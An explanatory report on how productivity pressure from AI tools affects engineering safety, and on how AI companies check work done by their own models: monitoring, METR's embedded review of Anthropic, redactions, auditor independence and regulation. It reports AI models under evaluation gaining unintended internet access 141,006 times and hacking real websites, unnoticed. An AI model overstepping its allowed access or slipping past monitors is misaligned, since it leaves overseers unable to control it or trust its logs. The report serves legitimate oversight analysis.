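Production pressure tests whether leaders mean what they say about safety. In Christian and colleagues' analysis, work pressure correlated with accidents at only 0.07 among individuals but 0.33 among groups. The group figure rests on three samples, and the paper's table shows the uncorrected correlation and the margin of error with minus signs, though a positive correlation fits the other results. *Behaving safely under pressure* (Bronkhorst, 2015) found a direct link between work pressure and safety behaviour among more than 6,000 Dutch health workers. A good safety climate offset some of the harm.

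AI tools can add to this pressure because managers expect them to save time immediately. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 54 developers in pairs at a large software company. Each pair worked on the same team, but one member used the company's AI coding assistant much more than the other. Over two months, the median frequent user used it on 33 days and the median infrequent user on 5.5.

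Many of the developers said managers now expected more from them because they had the tool. Tighter deadlines left them no time to learn how to use it well, so they went back to the methods they knew. Miller and colleagues call this the productivity pressure paradox, because the demand for faster work prevents people from learning what would make them faster. Some parts of the company did better by setting aside days for learning or having a colleague demonstrate the tool on one of the team's own tasks.

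Pressure can't be the whole explanation, since both members of a pair had the same manager. The interviews also took place in 2025, and many companies have since moved from occasional use of an assistant to agents that write most of the code. This probably matters for safety because engineers who have no time to learn how to use a tool also have no time to learn how it fails, which makes them less able to check its output.

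The company that told its engineers to double their pull requests reached its target, but human review became thinner. The case therefore does not fit the paradox well, although He et al. mention the paradox as a possible mechanism. For safety, a mandate that succeeds in this way may be more worrying than one that fails, because the productivity figures would give managers no reason to reconsider it.

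Two studies from September 2026 describe pressure on engineers to produce more with AI, even though its code can take longer to check. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), one software professional said that reviewing AI-written code with subtle errors had taken longer than writing the feature from scratch. Another said that bosses were "giving me more work to do in less time". Suppose an engineer used to finish ten features in a 40-hour week, spending three hours writing each one and one hour checking it. With AI, writing takes one hour but proper checking takes three, so the engineer still finishes ten. If the manager now expects 15 in the same 40 hours, writing takes 15 hours and leaves 25 for checking. The engineer can meet the target only by cutting the checking from three hours per feature to 1 hour 40 minutes.

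*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) examines a company that assessed how far its teams had adopted AI. Managers mostly saw the assessment as evidence of success. Developers felt pressured by it and were unsure what counted as good progress or whether falling behind would harm their careers. A safety climate survey could have the same effect if managers' bonuses depended on the score.

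These studies rely mainly on what developers said about their work. None of them measured safety culture and then counted failures in AI-assisted work, so any link between the two has to be inferred from other industries. A company could test for a link by surveying its teams on safety culture and counting the faults traced to each team over the following year. It would need about 134 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the −0.24 in Beus and colleagues' analysis.

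The link between accidents and climate survey answers may well be weaker in engineering. A factory worker who ignores a hazard may get hurt, and colleagues will see it happen. A faulty pump injures a patient in a hospital that the pump's developers have never visited. Unless someone tells the developers about the injury, they will give the same answers in next year's climate survey as in the last.

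## How do AI companies check engineering done by their own models?

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own models. A model that writes code for its successor can pass on a fault before anyone outside the company has used either model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check this work through reviewers, separate internal teams, board-level bodies and a growing number of outside evaluators. The most detailed outside check so far is an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR's conclusion was less reassuring than that of Anthropic's own public report, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. There appear to be no published figures on whether any of these checks has reduced failures.

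### How much people still read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, and that AI at least collaborates on more than 90%. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it.

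Some staff admit to this. An Anthropic employee said "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why", and the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Two remarks can't show how common the problem is, but Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, describes a similar way of working across the company. He says it relies mostly on automatic reviews and limits on what agents receive, and people step in only for exceptions.

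The number of agents is also growing. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with a shared database and "layered safety controls". A formal proof is unusually easy to check because a small, trusted program can verify every step, so people mainly have to check that the agents proved the right statement. No such program exists for most engineering. If 1,000 agents each finished one change an hour and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each change, the company would need about 167 people reviewing at all times.

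### Checks inside the companies

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists monitoring of pull requests and of staff use of Claude Code among the company's safeguards. Such monitoring can keep up with the agents, but a monitor that is also a Claude model may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that did the work.

Anthropic also has an internal Stress-Testing Team. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it let this team, and its technical employees more broadly, read the passages it had withheld from the public. Hundreds of informed readers make it harder for a company to misdescribe its work. The team's value as a check still depends on who controls its budget and whether product managers can overrule it.

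Anthropic says its employees can report problems in three ways: through an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for breaches of its safety policy. The company promises confidentiality so that staff need not fear retaliation. Like the nurse's report on the infusion pump, these reports help only if someone acts on them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the trust and the board must both approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic adds to what its competitors already create. An independent third party must review the report if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted".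 Anthropic therefore helps decide whether its own work needs an outside check. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, also has a section on external review.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives a similar role to a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group. The group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its own framework to cover large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It now reviews the safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough) for such use as well as for public launches. Both companies make the final decision themselves, and both have an interest in the model's success.

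METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its AI agents, and found weaknesses in it as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Anthropic's August risk report

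Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers its models as of 15 July, including "Model 2", which it uses internally and does not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty.

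Anthropic also gave Claude access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or withheld too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began with a statement of Claude's conflict of interest. The exercise is probably worth repeating, because no human team could search so much material that fast. But it has almost no technical independence, so a clean result should not reassure anyone on its own.

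The report's account of the incidents is more useful to an outsider than its overall rating. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's claim that it would notice if its models misbehaved. Models under evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

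The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a letter asking Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, a security company involved in the evaluations, had seen unusual activity before 23 July. The letter also asks whether anyone had collected the network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. This was a second request, sent because Anthropic's first reply had not answered the question about unusual activity. Logs that nobody is assigned to review are much like the pump's alarm records, which contained the late alarms but alerted nobody.

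Mowshowitz still thinks better of Anthropic for disclosing so much information it could have withheld. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the report but had not used it, and Mowshowitz recommends that it request one next time.

### What METR was allowed to see

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report's argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

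The terms of these reviews have varied. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it, but did neither.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer cooperation with independent evaluators. A team from METR would get "employee-like access", and the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team had six members and that Anthropic supplied their desks and equipment.

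METR's assessment of research acceleration ran from 12 August to 29 October and took roughly 28 person-weeks, or about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

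### What METR concluded

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the score gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

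METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with substantial uncertainty. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

The assessment also gives a reason for caution about staff estimates. In informal polls, Brinsa reports, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait days for the results, so a large gain in one person's speed can add little to the company's overall pace.

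### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

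METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can't judge for themselves whether progress will speed up further, because that depends on the bottlenecks. The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently.

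Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking for METR's full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not share the redacted material. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

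The same day, Byrne (2026) asked again in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, this time for a confidential copy by 11 December. This request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave, because sharing a copy with a few members of parliament does not automatically reveal it to competitors. The copy could leak, but Anthropic has already accepted that risk with METR.

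### Where METR and the company disagreed

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its speed. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just under 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

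The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. The public sentence was probably true as a best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to 2 and that the company thought it might be wrong. An outside reviewer could discover these omissions by comparing both versions, but not from the public version alone.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

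On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests METR's work may have influenced the statement, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and had legal reasons to disclose risks.

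### How independent was METR?

The three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012 give different answers:

| Kind | In METR's favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Sole control of its methods and conclusions | Worked from Anthropic's data and staff interviews, and did not try the unreleased models |
| Managerial | A separate organisation, free to disclose that redactions occurred | Anthropic could refuse requests, redact evidence and end the access |
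| Financial | Took no payment | Received free use of Anthropic's models, and one team member had a job offer from the company |

METR had reasonably good technical independence, since it made its own calculations and reached its own view. But it used free tokens (units of AI use) from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. If Claude helped to analyse Anthropic's data, a shared blind spot could have affected both the company's estimate and METR's check on it.

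Managerial independence was the weakest of the three. Partway through, and before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. An auditor with real authority would have finished it. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The team was more financially independent than the table may suggest. The member who had discussed a job with Anthropic declined the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works on the company's equipment depends on the company operationally to some extent, but the team could hardly examine internal systems from outside.

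SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that METR is not independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

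Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that the evaluators have less authority, because Anthropic can send them home and a bank can't do that to its supervisors. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it now looks weaker, since METR has publicly disagreed with the company about the threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing. Outsiders still can't know which criticisms METR considered and left out.

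### Four levels of assurance

The proposal for outside audits by Brundage and colleagues includes a scale for describing how much an audit can establish:

| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited assurance, mainly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum |
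| 2 | Company-wide risks, with more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Very high assurance, enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Like a level 2 audit, METR's assessment lasted months, involved confidential data and included interviews. But it answered one question about the speed of research, whereas a level 2 audit would also examine governance, risk management and security. Even a level 2 audit would not rule out deception, so METR had to assume that the data Anthropic showed it were complete and genuine.

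Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine safety culture as well as policies, because a company's risks don't come from its models alone. For example, a policy may require someone to read the network logs even though nobody does. Auditors would assess culture and governance in depth at intervals, and continuously check things that change faster, such as software settings. They could interview staff to learn whether anyone had stopped a training run, and what happened to that person afterwards.

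The proposal is also meant to address the problems that METR faced. Auditors would disclose financial relationships and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and its board would receive the unredacted report even if the public did not. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate AI models and could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

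Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing. A financial auditor checks accounts against settled rules, but AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, auditors can verify that a company followed its policy but not that the policy ensures safety. Verifying compliance would still have helped with the network logs.

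Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that its auditors check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand the work. They propose comprehension audits in which contributors would need a deep understanding of a project's design, how its code behaves and how they carried out the project. Contributors would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release.

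### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The duties apply whether or not a company signs the code, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

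Under the code, companies should promote a healthy risk culture. In the code's examples, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risk are independent enough to do so fairly. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts on reports made through internal channels. These resemble the habits that climate questionnaires measure and have the same weakness, because a company can run a survey every year without stopping any unsafe releases.

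The code also requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate these models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is practical while there are few evaluators, but will be harder to justify as their number grows.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), explains that the Illinois law signed in July is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the beginning of 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028. A legal duty would remove one of METR's main problems, since a company could no longer avoid outside scrutiny by declining to invite anyone. How much the audits find will depend on what auditors may see and who pays them. The audits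 will also start more than a year after METR's assessment, and by then the companies may be using models several generations newer.

### What employees fear

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

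OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's answer is consistent with the main concern here, which is that an unreleased model can still write code for its successor, and fewer outsiders can notice a mistake.

"Many employees" is imprecise, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. An anonymous survey of the kind the European code describes would give a better estimate, particularly if an outside body ran it and published the results by team. The report still suggests that internal debate has not settled the matter. It doesn't show that the reporting channels have failed, since staff may also have used them and found that their managers shared the concern but disagreed about what to do.

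### Have these checks reduced failures?

The companies publish many numbers about AI-assisted research, but few about what their checks catch. Bodkin and colleagues list measures of productivity, experiment speed, agents' success rate and how often people have to intervene. A falling intervention rate could mean that the agents are making fewer mistakes or that people have stopped checking their work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what value of any of these measures it would slow down.

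Anthropic's risk ratings are judgements, not counts of failures, and the company said it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty. METR's work exposed a misleading sentence and weak evidence in earlier reports, so the public is better informed. That could lead to safer decisions, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a more direct measure proposed by Chan and colleagues. A company would look back at the defects it found, sort them by severity, and record how much human and automated review each had received and how long it had gone undetected. These figures would arrive late and omit defects that nobody has found, but they would still show whether serious defects go undetected longer in work that only an AI system has reviewed. The evaluations with unintended internet access would be a good first case. Investigators could establish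 how many runs took place before anyone checked, and who was responsible for checking.
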